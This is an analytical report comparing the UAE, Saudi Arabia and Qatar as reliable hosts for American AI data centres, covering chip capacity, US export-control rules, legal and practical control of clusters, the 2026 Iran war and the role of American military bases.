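# The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar compared as reliable hosts for American AI compute

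## What is being hosted, and what a reliable host would have to do

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are monarchies on the Persian Gulf that grew rich on oil and gas and have relied for decades on American arms and bases. All three now want a role in artificial intelligence, and each has a national AI company: G42 in the UAE, Humain in Saudi Arabia and Qai in Qatar. They mainly offer American firms a place to put computers. If the plans hold, some of the computers that run American AI will be in countries whose governments are on good terms with Washington but have interests of their own.

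Some of the risk is what any foreign investor faces, such as delays or changes in the tax rules. It is harder to predict what each government would do if a political or military crisis broke out during very fast AI progress. People could only speculate about this until 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and Iran fired on the Gulf states. How those states responded provides some evidence.

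### Chips and megawatts

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house and power them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites by satellite, uses "compute" a little more narrowly. Its *Methodology* counts only the capacity of the AI chips at a site.

The industry measures compute by chips or by electric power. Chip counts are usually converted into equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, describes a data centre's capacity as the space and power it needs, typically given in kilowatts or megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, which SiliconANGLE (2025) equates with the electricity use of about 700,000 homes.

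Power is often the more practical measure because it limits how much computing equipment a site can hold and outsiders can estimate it. Chips turn electricity into heat, so outsiders can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, which is visible from above. According to Epoch AI's *introducing the frontier data centers hub*, a whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as the computing equipment inside it, so a site with 1,000 MW of chips needs about 1,300 MW of supply. A headline figure in gigawatts may refer to either the chips or the whole facility.

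Megawatts are also an imperfect measure of how much computing a site can do. For Stargate UAE, the largest of the Gulf projects, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 253,000 H100 equivalents in the first 200 MW and about 2 million in the full 1,000 MW. Computing would grow about eightfold while power grows fivefold, presumably because the later halls would get better chips.

### Why American companies build in the Gulf

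A company that wants a gigawatt of AI chips needs a very large power supply, a large plot of land, tens of billions of dollars and permission to start soon. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both marketed themselves as dependable providers of the land and plentiful energy AI developers want, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

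The Emirati campus is the clearest case. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments described a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi that would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. They also said that nearly half of the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for an AI service to respond quickly. But the power supply has limits. Zanon (2026) noted in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full size could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand.

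Capital may matter as much as power. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in November 2026, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Saudi Arabia ties investment to hosting more openly. Humain plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that it will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to set up a workforce in the kingdom. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, also found that the Saudi state has become less free with its own money. The sovereign wealth fund that created Humain wants its companies to draw on it less, and Humain is preparing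 to sell shares to the public. For an American company short of cash, using a Gulf data centre can therefore be a condition of Gulf investment, which gives the host something to bargain with besides the site.

Speed is the advantage with the least evidence behind it. The large sites that Epoch AI has tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power. Builders began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, about two and a half years later. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, fell more than a year behind schedule. The pace is respectable, but speed alone is not a reason to choose the Gulf.

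### What stands in each state

Stargate is a data-centre venture of OpenAI, the American software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate UAE, its first cluster outside the United States, is the 1 GW opening phase of the planned 5 GW campus. G42 leads the project. The first 200 MW are due in 2026, but on 23 November Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in operation. Its forecast of 200 MW by December is a year old and rests on satellite images from November 2025, which showed two buildings partly complete and no clear sign of a third. The 200 MW should not be counted as operating until there is a report that they are.

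The other 4 GW have become less certain. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them because of the war, and four of the six expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. The report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), also included G42's reply that work was going ahead as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. The two accounts are compatible, since the first phase is going ahead with some added protection while the plan for the rest is still open.

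Saudi figures need more care because the best-known one covers data centres of every kind, not just those for AI. That total grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, as Hancock reported from official data. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, but much less has reached the building stage. At Oxagon, the industrial part of the new city of Neom on the Red Sea, Humain is building a campus with a planned 360 MW that should open in phases from the last quarter of 2027. Its first customer is Nebius, a Dutch-based cloud company, which has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Humain has also announced 84 MW of Nvidia systems, including 50 MW for an American customer that it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's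 Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Even if the two projects do not overlap, they add up to 444 MW, less than a quarter of the 2030 target. Humain also has deals or partnerships with xAI, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, but a partnership does not mean that chips have been installed.

Qatar has far less, and so far offers little to an American AI laboratory looking for a second site. In October 2026 Qai was installing its first chips in an existing data centre run by MEEZA, a Qatari operator. Neither company gave a figure in megawatts. Qai's operations chief, quoted in Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026), said it had installed the most advanced chips "compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests that the building limited which chips it could use. The service is for businesses that want their data to stay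 under Qatari jurisdiction.

| State | Operating | Under construction or installation | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE: 0 MW on 23 November 2026 | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE, due by the end of 2026 | Another 800 MW of Stargate UAE, projected for January 2028; a further 4 GW, probably at several sites |
| Saudi Arabia | 467 MW across data centres of all kinds in early 2026; no separate AI figure | Humain's Neom campus, 360 MW planned, in phases from late 2027 | 84 MW of Nvidia systems; 1.9 GW in total by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 |
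| Qatar | No AI figure | Qai's initial deployment at MEEZA, size undisclosed | No power target given with the deployment |

The table leaves out ordinary cloud data centres in the UAE, such as Amazon's. Most of the American AI compute it lists has not yet reached the Gulf, so companies and officials can still act on a judgement about the hosts before the chips arrive.

### The Iran war

The war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the region. Washington and Tehran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April (Xinhua, *Timeline*, 2026). President Trump later extended it indefinitely while maintaining a blockade of Iranian ports (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?*, 2026). In mid-June the two governments reached a preliminary deal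 with a two-month negotiating period, and talks opened on 21 June (The Jakarta Post, *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war*, 2026), but they were exchanging limited strikes again before the end of the month. On 7 July, after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, US forces hit more than 80 targets in Iran (ABC News, *US hit over 80 targets in airstrikes*, 2026), and Iran struck back at Gulf states that host American troops. Fighting has since continued at a lower level. On 18 November Kuwait and Bahrain reported Iranian attacks, and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen said it had destroyed a cruise missile that the Houthis, Iran's Yemeni allies, had launched towards Riyadh (Alashray, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, 2026). On 7 December talks were still stalled and the blockade was still in force (ABC News, *Iran live updates*,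 2026). British maritime monitors had logged six incidents involving tankers in three days, one of them off the Emirati port of Khor Fakkan.

### Hosts, owners and three tests

The host is the state where a data centre is located. The owner is the company that owns or controls the chips. An owner-friendly host lets the owner run its compute, redirect it to other work, shut it down or take it away, and does not seize it, block it or use it as leverage.

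In the Gulf, the owner of the chips can be closely tied to the host state. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI only uses them. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Humain belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. An American company that rents chips from either firm has a contract to use them but can't ship them home. Ownership could still shift towards the Americans, since G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Hancock. Until it does, a company like OpenAI needs the host to respect its use of the chips, much as an owner would need the host to respect its property.

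Redirecting compute may cause the most friction. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. A company in a race might prefer to move chips from that work to research. A host that had expected the service could object with some justification while remaining on good terms with the United States.

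The US government decides which advanced chips may leave the country and on what terms, and its interests can differ from those of the company that owns them. In an emergency, it might want a cluster switched off that the company wanted to keep running, and a host that obeyed the government would then be failing the company.

A host is reliable if it stays willing, the owner keeps control, and the site keeps working. Willingness is political. Pressure from a neighbour, China or the host's own public can end it, and it can differ from one request to the next. DW's *Renewed US-Iran war is hitting Gulf countries hard* (2026) reports that at one stage of the war Saudi Arabia refused to let the United States use its airspace to bomb Iran. Control depends on law and on practical details, such as who holds the passwords and who can enter the building. To keep working, the site needs power, cooling,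 network cables and staff, and it must not be hit.

A host can do well on one of these and badly on another. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two data centres in the UAE that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and in September the company still listed its services in the region as disrupted. There is no sign that the Emirati government had turned against Amazon or taken anything from it. A data centre could also be safe from missiles but useless to its owner because the government would supply power only in return for a political favour.

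### Why fast progress raises the stakes

A takeoff is a period of very fast AI progress, most often imagined as the result of AI systems doing much of the work of improving AI. A takeoff-era crisis is a political or military emergency during such a period, when control of compute could decide who leads. Computing sites could affect national power even without a takeoff. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. A takeoff would shorten the time in which this could happen.

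Even at the present pace, an idle cluster's share of the world's AI compute shrinks quickly. Global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, it grows about 15 percent during a six-week outage, which a cluster's owner can tolerate, but more than triples during a year-long one.

If AI systems compressed a year of research into six weeks, a six-week outage would set the owner back about as much as a year-long outage does today. No one knows whether progress would be that fast. The supply of chips could not grow at that pace, because manufacturing and construction take time, and this makes existing clusters more valuable. If a gigawatt of new capacity takes at least a year to build, nobody can replace a lost gigawatt before the period that mattered is over.

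The usual remedies for a bad host would also be of little use during a takeoff. A mining company whose pit a government has seized can go to arbitration and may recover its money some years later. An AI company that lost its chips could win the same award and still not regain its position, because its rivals would have been using their chips in the meantime. If the host or someone else had also been using the seized chips, the owner would have been better off if they had been destroyed.

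A fair objection to all this is that the Gulf's share is small. The 60-odd largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 come to about 12 million H100 equivalents, or some 27 percent of deployed AI compute, according to figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which implies a world total of roughly 44 million. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be a little over half of one percent of that total. The full gigawatt would still be under one percent in 2028 if world capacity kept growing at Emberson's rate, so losing it would barely reduce the world's compute.

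The company using the cluster would notice its loss. Those 60 sites average about 200,000 H100 equivalents each, so even the first 200 MW would be larger than the average site, and the full cluster would be ten times as large. In quiet times, a company that lost such a site could shift work to spare machines elsewhere. During a takeoff, it would probably have no spare machines, and every job it moved would displace another.

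## Who controls the chips in law and in practice

Several parties can share control of an AI cluster. The chips have a legal owner and the site has an operator, while the US government regulates where American chips may go and the host country has jurisdiction over the site. In the Gulf, these are usually different parties.

### Four kinds of control

Title is legal ownership. The owner can sell the chips, borrow against them, claim compensation if someone takes them, and ship them home if its contracts and export rules allow it. Operation is the daily running of the site. The operator chooses which jobs the chips run, holds the administrator passwords and encryption keys, and decides who may enter the data halls.

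One company can own the chips while others operate them, as is probably the case with Stargate UAE. G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI, according to a company statement published by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. G42 probably owns the chips, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster under the plan the partners announced in May 2025. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* describes an arrangement in which American customers will use and resell computing power from a G42 facility. OpenAI could therefore have administrative access to the cluster while G42 has physical possession of the chips and the building.

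US export law still applies to chips after they are sold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover the first shipment, any later shipment to a third country, and transfers between parties inside the same country. A company in Abu Dhabi that bought Nvidia chips legally may still need an export licence from BIS to transfer them to another company in the same city.

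The host's police power is its ability to make and enforce law on its territory. The host can send officers into a building, cut the electricity, refuse visas to engineers, hold a shipment at customs or requisition equipment. It needs no contract to do any of this, although a contract may make that expensive.

If the Emirati government ordered OpenAI to stop a training run and OpenAI refused, the government could cut the power within minutes. OpenAI could keep others from getting its models by erasing them from the site before it lost its connection. Washington could stop further chip shipments, which would hurt G42 over the following year but would not restart the run. Whoever held title to the chips could sue. In a crisis, then, the host's police power determines the immediate outcome. Control of operations affects how much the host gains by using that power, export law affects how much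 it loses later, and title mostly determines who gets compensation.

An operator's passwords protect its models and data better than its chips, because a state that controlled the building and had competent engineers could wipe the machines and install other software. In ordinary times a conflict would rarely get that far, because the host wants the next shipment of chips and the company wants to keep its investment.

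### The UAE rule of 10 July 2026

The export regulations sort countries into groups, which help determine what American firms can send them without applying for a licence each time. Until July 2026 the UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern over chemical and biological weapons and over missiles, respectively. BIS then removed it from both and added it to Country Group A:5, which is for close partners (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*). The change makes it easier to send the UAE certain military goods, satellites and equipment for oil, desalination and nuclear power, though BIS expects it to save only about 50 licence applications a year.

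BIS's licence requirement for advanced AI chips is worldwide on paper, but BIS enforces it mainly for countries in certain D groups and exempts those that are also in A:5. Moving the UAE to the new group would, on its own, have ended enforcement for nearly every buyer in the country, which was further than BIS wanted to go. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of named recipients. Both the party that receives the chips and every end user must be on the list. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that listing the purchaser is not enough.

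The list includes Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also includes G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which may receive chips but not the other sensitive goods that A:5 status makes available. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries may receive both: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list and would have to apply. The Secretary of Commerce must decide on an application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

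BIS set no limit on how many chips these recipients may import. It also promised to "favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. That promise is weaker than a place on the list because MGX still needs a licence for each transaction, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The exemption for government agencies covers transfers inside the UAE as well as imports. If a ministry took over an American company's chips, the transfer would apparently need no US chip licence, although a seizure by a state-owned company would. This leaves out an obvious legal obstacle to a government takeover. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to approve of seizures, and its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users would still apply.

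The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for US interests, including in the war against Iran, and its commitment to keep American technology from being diverted. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American data centres. The rule itself adds that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, that its investments in the United States exceed $1 trillion and that BIS has an export control officer in the country. These are reasons to trust the UAE with technology and to reward it, but none is a commitment about how it would treat an American company's cluster in a crisis.

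The permission is also not hard to withdraw. BIS issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, because the law exempts export-control rules from both, and it could tighten the rule the same way.

### Security and conflict-of-interest objections

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE's help against Iran did not necessarily show that it could keep a data centre secure. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which takes his remark from the Wall Street Journal, also quotes critics who fear that the rule could hurt the United States in its AI race with China or who object to putting so much computing power abroad.

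Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and environment, had been more specific in February, when he told a congressional hearing that G42 was building a monitoring system to American requirements so that US officials could check whether anyone was using its clusters in breach of export rules. He called the system "unprecedented" (TNW, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, 2026). If it works as described, it answers much of the worry about Chinese customers, but it does little to assure an American company that the host will leave its work alone.

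The other objection concerns Emirati financial ties to President Trump's family. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which is affiliated with the family. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs G42, had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial shortly before Trump returned to office. After a BIS rule singled out MGX for favourable treatment, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the rule "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

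The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and TNW found no ruling of improper conduct against anyone involved. When Democrats raised the World Liberty purchase at the February hearing, Helberg replied that they were wrong to assume the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the United States wants to export AI chips. His answer is fairly persuasive about chip exports in general, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar have also received approvals. It is less persuasive about the sentence on MGX, which came five months later without a separate reason from BIS.

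A company deciding where to put a cluster is concerned more narrowly with whether the permission will last. If that permission rests partly on one president's relations with one ruling family, a later president or a hostile Congress could end it even if nobody did anything wrong.

### How far G42 has got in becoming American

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two companies must apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by then. Missing the deadline would therefore return the decision to Commerce, which could attach new conditions, but it would not bar them from buying chips.

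Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define what it means to "become U.S. companies". G42 might only have to register a new parent company in the United States, which could leave Sheikh Tahnoun in charge, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans, which would normally end his control.

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Emirati officials had indicated a plan for American investors to own most of G42. On 3 September Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was in exploratory talks with investors to raise billions of dollars. The next day Bloomberg reported on the possible majority sale to American companies and mentioned another option, a new entity in the United States. G42's executives had not made a final decision, and the company would not comment on the talks. With about four months left, neither G42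 nor an American buyer has announced an agreement, so the conversion is still under discussion.

G42's earlier concessions did not exempt it from seeking permission for its chips, and the permission it got was temporary. G42 had removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and took a seat on its board. The American private equity firm Silver Lake is also a shareholder.

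The deadline matters for Stargate UAE because most of its chips are due after April 2027. If G42 lost its status, OpenAI or Oracle could try to import the later chips in its own name, since the American companies' permissions have no expiry date. G42 could not be a recipient or end user in that transaction, and the American companies would probably have to find the capital. Both this arrangement and a real sale of G42 would move title to the chips towards American companies.

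An American G42 would be a real but limited gain for them. It would be easier to sue in American courts, and its shareholders could replace managers who put Emirati interests first. But its main site would still be in Abu Dhabi, powered by Emirati electricity, and Sheikh Tahnoun would still be the UAE's national security adviser even if he sold every share.

### The Qatari and Saudi approvals

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for Qai, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's current term for AI.

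Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) describes the 200,000 chips as going to data centres owned by American companies. The department describes the data centres as "operated" by American companies, which would allow a Qatari landlord or investor to own the building, or even the chips.

The security terms cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on who the customers are. BIS is to monitor compliance continuously. The department did not explain how inspections would work or what Qatar would lose if it broke the terms. The published terms all protect the United States against misuse of the chips but give the American operator no protection against Qatar.

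The figures are upper limits. A current Nvidia chip draws very roughly 2 kW, including its share of the server, so 300,000 would need roughly 600 MW. Qatar has no announced AI site of that size. Until someone builds one, the deal is mainly evidence of what the US government is willing to allow.

Saudi Arabia's published approval is much smaller. In November 2025 Commerce authorised Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips, enough for perhaps 70 MW. It allowed G42 the same number, but G42 has since moved to licence-free imports. On 1 December 2026 Morningstar still gave 35,000 as Saudi Arabia's figure, compared with 300,000 for Qatar. Humain's more recent plan for 84 MW of Nvidia systems could use about 42,000 chips at the same rough power per chip, so it may need more than the published approval allows.

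The Saudi approval went to Humain, and there is no public split of the chips between Humain and American operators. According to figures in The National, Humain's unnamed American customer would get about 60 percent of the planned 84 MW, but it may not operate the machines. If Humain's staff run them, the American company is roughly a tenant.

| State | Chips that Washington allows | Share under American operation | National AI company |
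|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | No numerical limit for listed recipients | No fixed share; eight US companies may import freely | G42 and Core42 may import freely until 6 April 2027 |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000, approved in November 2025 | None reserved in the published approval | All 35,000 for Humain |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Up to 200,000, or two thirds | Up to 100,000 for Qai |

Qatar offers American operators the clearest terms, and the UAE the most generous. Saudi Arabia is behind on both counts, although that could change quickly. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if Washington considers similar treatment for other Gulf states.

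### What Washington can do about chips already installed

Export controls are strongest before a chip leaves the United States. Afterwards, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse licences for the next shipment, remove a company from the UAE list, and restrict the spare parts, software and technical services that a site needs. It can also put a company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American firms may not supply without a licence. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, Commerce threatened countries that tolerate evasion with several of these measures, as well as import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. Commerce wrote the rule with Chinese customers in mind, but it could use most of the same measures against a host that seized an American cluster.

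The November rule also shows how much control Washington now claims over chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from renting abroad the computing power they may not import. Suppliers need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is low, at about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to later transfers and changes of use, even if the present holder had no part in the original sale.

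Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", which would mostly affect machines not yet delivered rather than those already running. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments open to challenge.

BIS was also cautious about installed chips earlier in the year. Its May 2026 guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they had, though only "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS evidently thinks it could demand more, but a demand would work only if the operator obeyed it.

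An American operator would probably comply with a US order to shut down a cluster abroad. OpenAI and Oracle are subject to US law wherever they work, so such an order could lead them to shut down a cluster in Abu Dhabi within hours. American operation therefore makes it harder for the host to misuse a site, but both the US and host governments can interrupt the company's work.

The US government has no comparable power where the host's own company runs the machines. It cannot switch the chips off, collect them or make the local police admit an American engineer. Without American parts and support, the chips would keep running on the software already installed, but the site would lose machines to faults over months and fall behind newer clusters elsewhere.

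Losing future chips is a serious penalty for a government that plans to be in the AI business for decades, and in normal conditions it should deter all three hosts. During a takeoff it might deter them less, because a government that expected the next six months to decide who leads could accept losing chips due in 2028. It could deter a host more if a large shipment were only weeks away, because the host would then have something to lose within those six months. Washington's influence therefore depends on how many chips are still on order when the crisis comes, and it shrinks as a site nears completion.

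### Data embassies and other host law

A host can also limit its own powers by law. The best-known example is the data embassy, a data centre that receives some of the protections of a diplomatic mission. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, where it keeps backups of important state records. Under a treaty the two countries signed in 2017, Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's consent.

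Saudi Arabia proposed to offer something similar to businesses. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, which would allow three kinds of hub. The first is a data centre for a foreign government's own use. The second is a data centre that a company operates under an arrangement with a foreign government, and that country's law would apply to it. In the third, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store a customer's data under the law of a chosen foreign state. The law's status is unclear, and companies should treat it as a proposal until the kingdom publishes an enacted text.

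Even if Saudi Arabia enacted the law, it would protect data more than chips. It would help settle whose courts can demand a customer's files, which matters to a bank or a ministry. An AI company in a crisis would care more about electricity, access for its staff and the right to remove its equipment. The king could also amend the law by decree. A treaty with the United States would be harder to abandon, because breaking it would turn a commercial quarrel into a dispute between governments.

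The UAE and Qatar have financial zones with their own commercial law and English-language courts. These zones help companies enforce contracts, but the state's criminal law still applies inside them, and a large data centre would normally be built outside them. The Saudi and Qatari investment laws allow the state to expropriate property in the public interest if it pays compensation. The United States had no bilateral investment treaty with any of the three countries when the first of these projects began in 2025, so a company that wanted international arbitration would have needed to write it into its contract with the host.

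## What American bases secure, and what they do not

All three states host American troops and plan to host American chips. The troops do not guarantee the chips' security, because a government that relies on the US Air Force could still interfere with an American data centre. The war with Iran was a partial test of this, as Washington repeatedly wanted more from its Gulf hosts than they were happy to give.

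### The three bases and the permissions behind them

Al Udeid, in Qatar, is the largest US base in the Middle East and had about 10,000 troops before the war. It holds the forward headquarters of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the region, and the centre that controls all US air activity there. Elliott Abrams, special representative for Iran in Donald Trump's first term, writes in *Rising U.S. Casualties in the Iran War Should Force a Rethink* that the base is 170 miles from Iran. He adds that Qatar spent between $1 billion and $2 billion building it in 1996 and has since spent more than $6 billion on its upkeep. For years the arrangement was so delicate that US officers would say only that the base was somewhere "in southwest Asia", according to Rising, Gambrell and Lidman (2025) in *The $8 billion Al Udeid Air Base that Iran attacked*.

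The US and Emirati air forces share Al Dhafra, a base south of Abu Dhabi. *Iran’s Strikes on the Gulf States*, from the US-funded broadcaster Alhurra, describes it as a major hub for American air operations. Prewar estimates usually put about 3,500 US personnel in the UAE as a whole.

Prince Sultan Air Base is about 60 km south of Riyadh. A 2024 White House letter reported 2,321 US troops in Saudi Arabia. Many of them were at this base, running Patriot and THAAD missile defences. The United States also keeps fighters and refuelling tankers there. American forces left Prince Sultan in 2003 and came back in 2019, so the US presence has been less continuous than in Qatar.

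The legal basis for the US presence also differs among the three countries. Gause (2026), in *American Bases in the Gulf*, distinguishes the formal US base in Qatar from the arrangements in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which give Washington access to facilities the host owns. By 1994 the United States had defence agreements with Qatar, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI), which does not list one with Saudi Arabia. The full terms of the agreements are not public, so each side's conduct is a better guide than the text to what it may refuse.

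The US military calls the permissions it needs "access, basing and overflight". Access means using a host's runways, ports and fuel, basing means keeping forces there, and overflight means crossing the host's airspace. A host can grant one and refuse another, or allow all three for one operation and none for the next. Which host's permission matters most depends on geography. *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a US official told NBC News that Saudi Arabia and Jordan are critical for basing, Kuwait for overflight, and Oman for overflight and naval logistics. The official also said that some routes have no alternative.

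In practice, a host has less power to refuse once American forces have arrived. Most of these sites are host-nation bases with American compounds inside them, and the US commands its own people and aircraft. *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* (2026), published by the Middle East business publication MEED, argues that Gulf governments could not enforce their objections when the war began, because the forces were already in place under American command. It also says that a credible threat to revoke access is the only firm leverage a host has, and that the threat gets harder to make as the host comes to depend more on the United States.

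### Why a base might protect a data centre

The argument that American bases make a country a reliable host for AI compute has three premises. The first is that the host depends on the United States for its defence and would not risk that protection over AI compute. The second is that American troops are nearby if something goes wrong. The third is that a government that has hosted those troops for decades has shown that it sides with the United States.

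The Gulf states depend on the United States for their defense, but much of this dependence comes from weapons rather than troops. Bruno Schmidt-Feuerheerd, an Oxford political scientist quoted in DW's *Iran War* (2026), said that none of the Gulf's newer partners, such as China and Turkey, is "a genuine military alternative" to the United States. Gulf states normally need American approval even to lend each other Patriot interceptors, and the Trump administration had to issue a waiver in March so that they could. Allison Minor, who worked on the Arabian Peninsula at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, has said that arms sales and intelligence sharing could continue with a smaller troop presence. A government worried about its supply of interceptors therefore has a reason to treat American companies well whether or not it hosts an American base.

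Washington also depends on the hosts. It cannot move a runway and an air operations centre in a week, and if it needs them for a war, it has less freedom to punish the host for something else. Suppose Qatar cut the power to an American company's data centre while US commanders were running an air campaign from Al Udeid. The company would want the White House to threaten Qatar, but the Pentagon might well ask it not to. In that case, the base would protect Qatar from American pressure.

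Of the three premises, the one about force on the spot is the weakest when the threat comes from the host itself. The Americans at these bases mostly fly and maintain aircraft, run air defences and plan operations. If Emirati police shut American engineers out of a data centre, sending US troops to get them back in would mean using force against a partner on its own territory, and it would probably end American use of Al Dhafra. It is hard to imagine a president doing that for a company's servers. A president might do it for chips he thought would decide a war, but by then the hosting relationship would have largely broken down.

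Troops are more useful against outsiders. Gause points out that the Gulf monarchies suffered very few conventional attacks in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and that the only one by a state was Iran's 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities. He thinks deterrence failed in 2026 because the United States stopped using its power to preserve the existing order and went to war to overturn Iran's government, which left Iran with no reason for restraint. If he is right, a base does much less to protect a data centre when the United States has started the fighting than when it wants calm, and the data centre's owner has no say in that choice.

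Gause argues that American bases result from the Gulf states' security relationship with Washington rather than causing it. He doubts that Iran would have spared these states if they had cooperated in the war without hosting bases. A base is therefore decent evidence of a long relationship, but that relationship also includes trade, finance and technology, which one can observe directly. Saudi Arabia also shows that bases and alignment are only loosely connected, since it remained an American partner during the 16 years when US forces were mostly gone.

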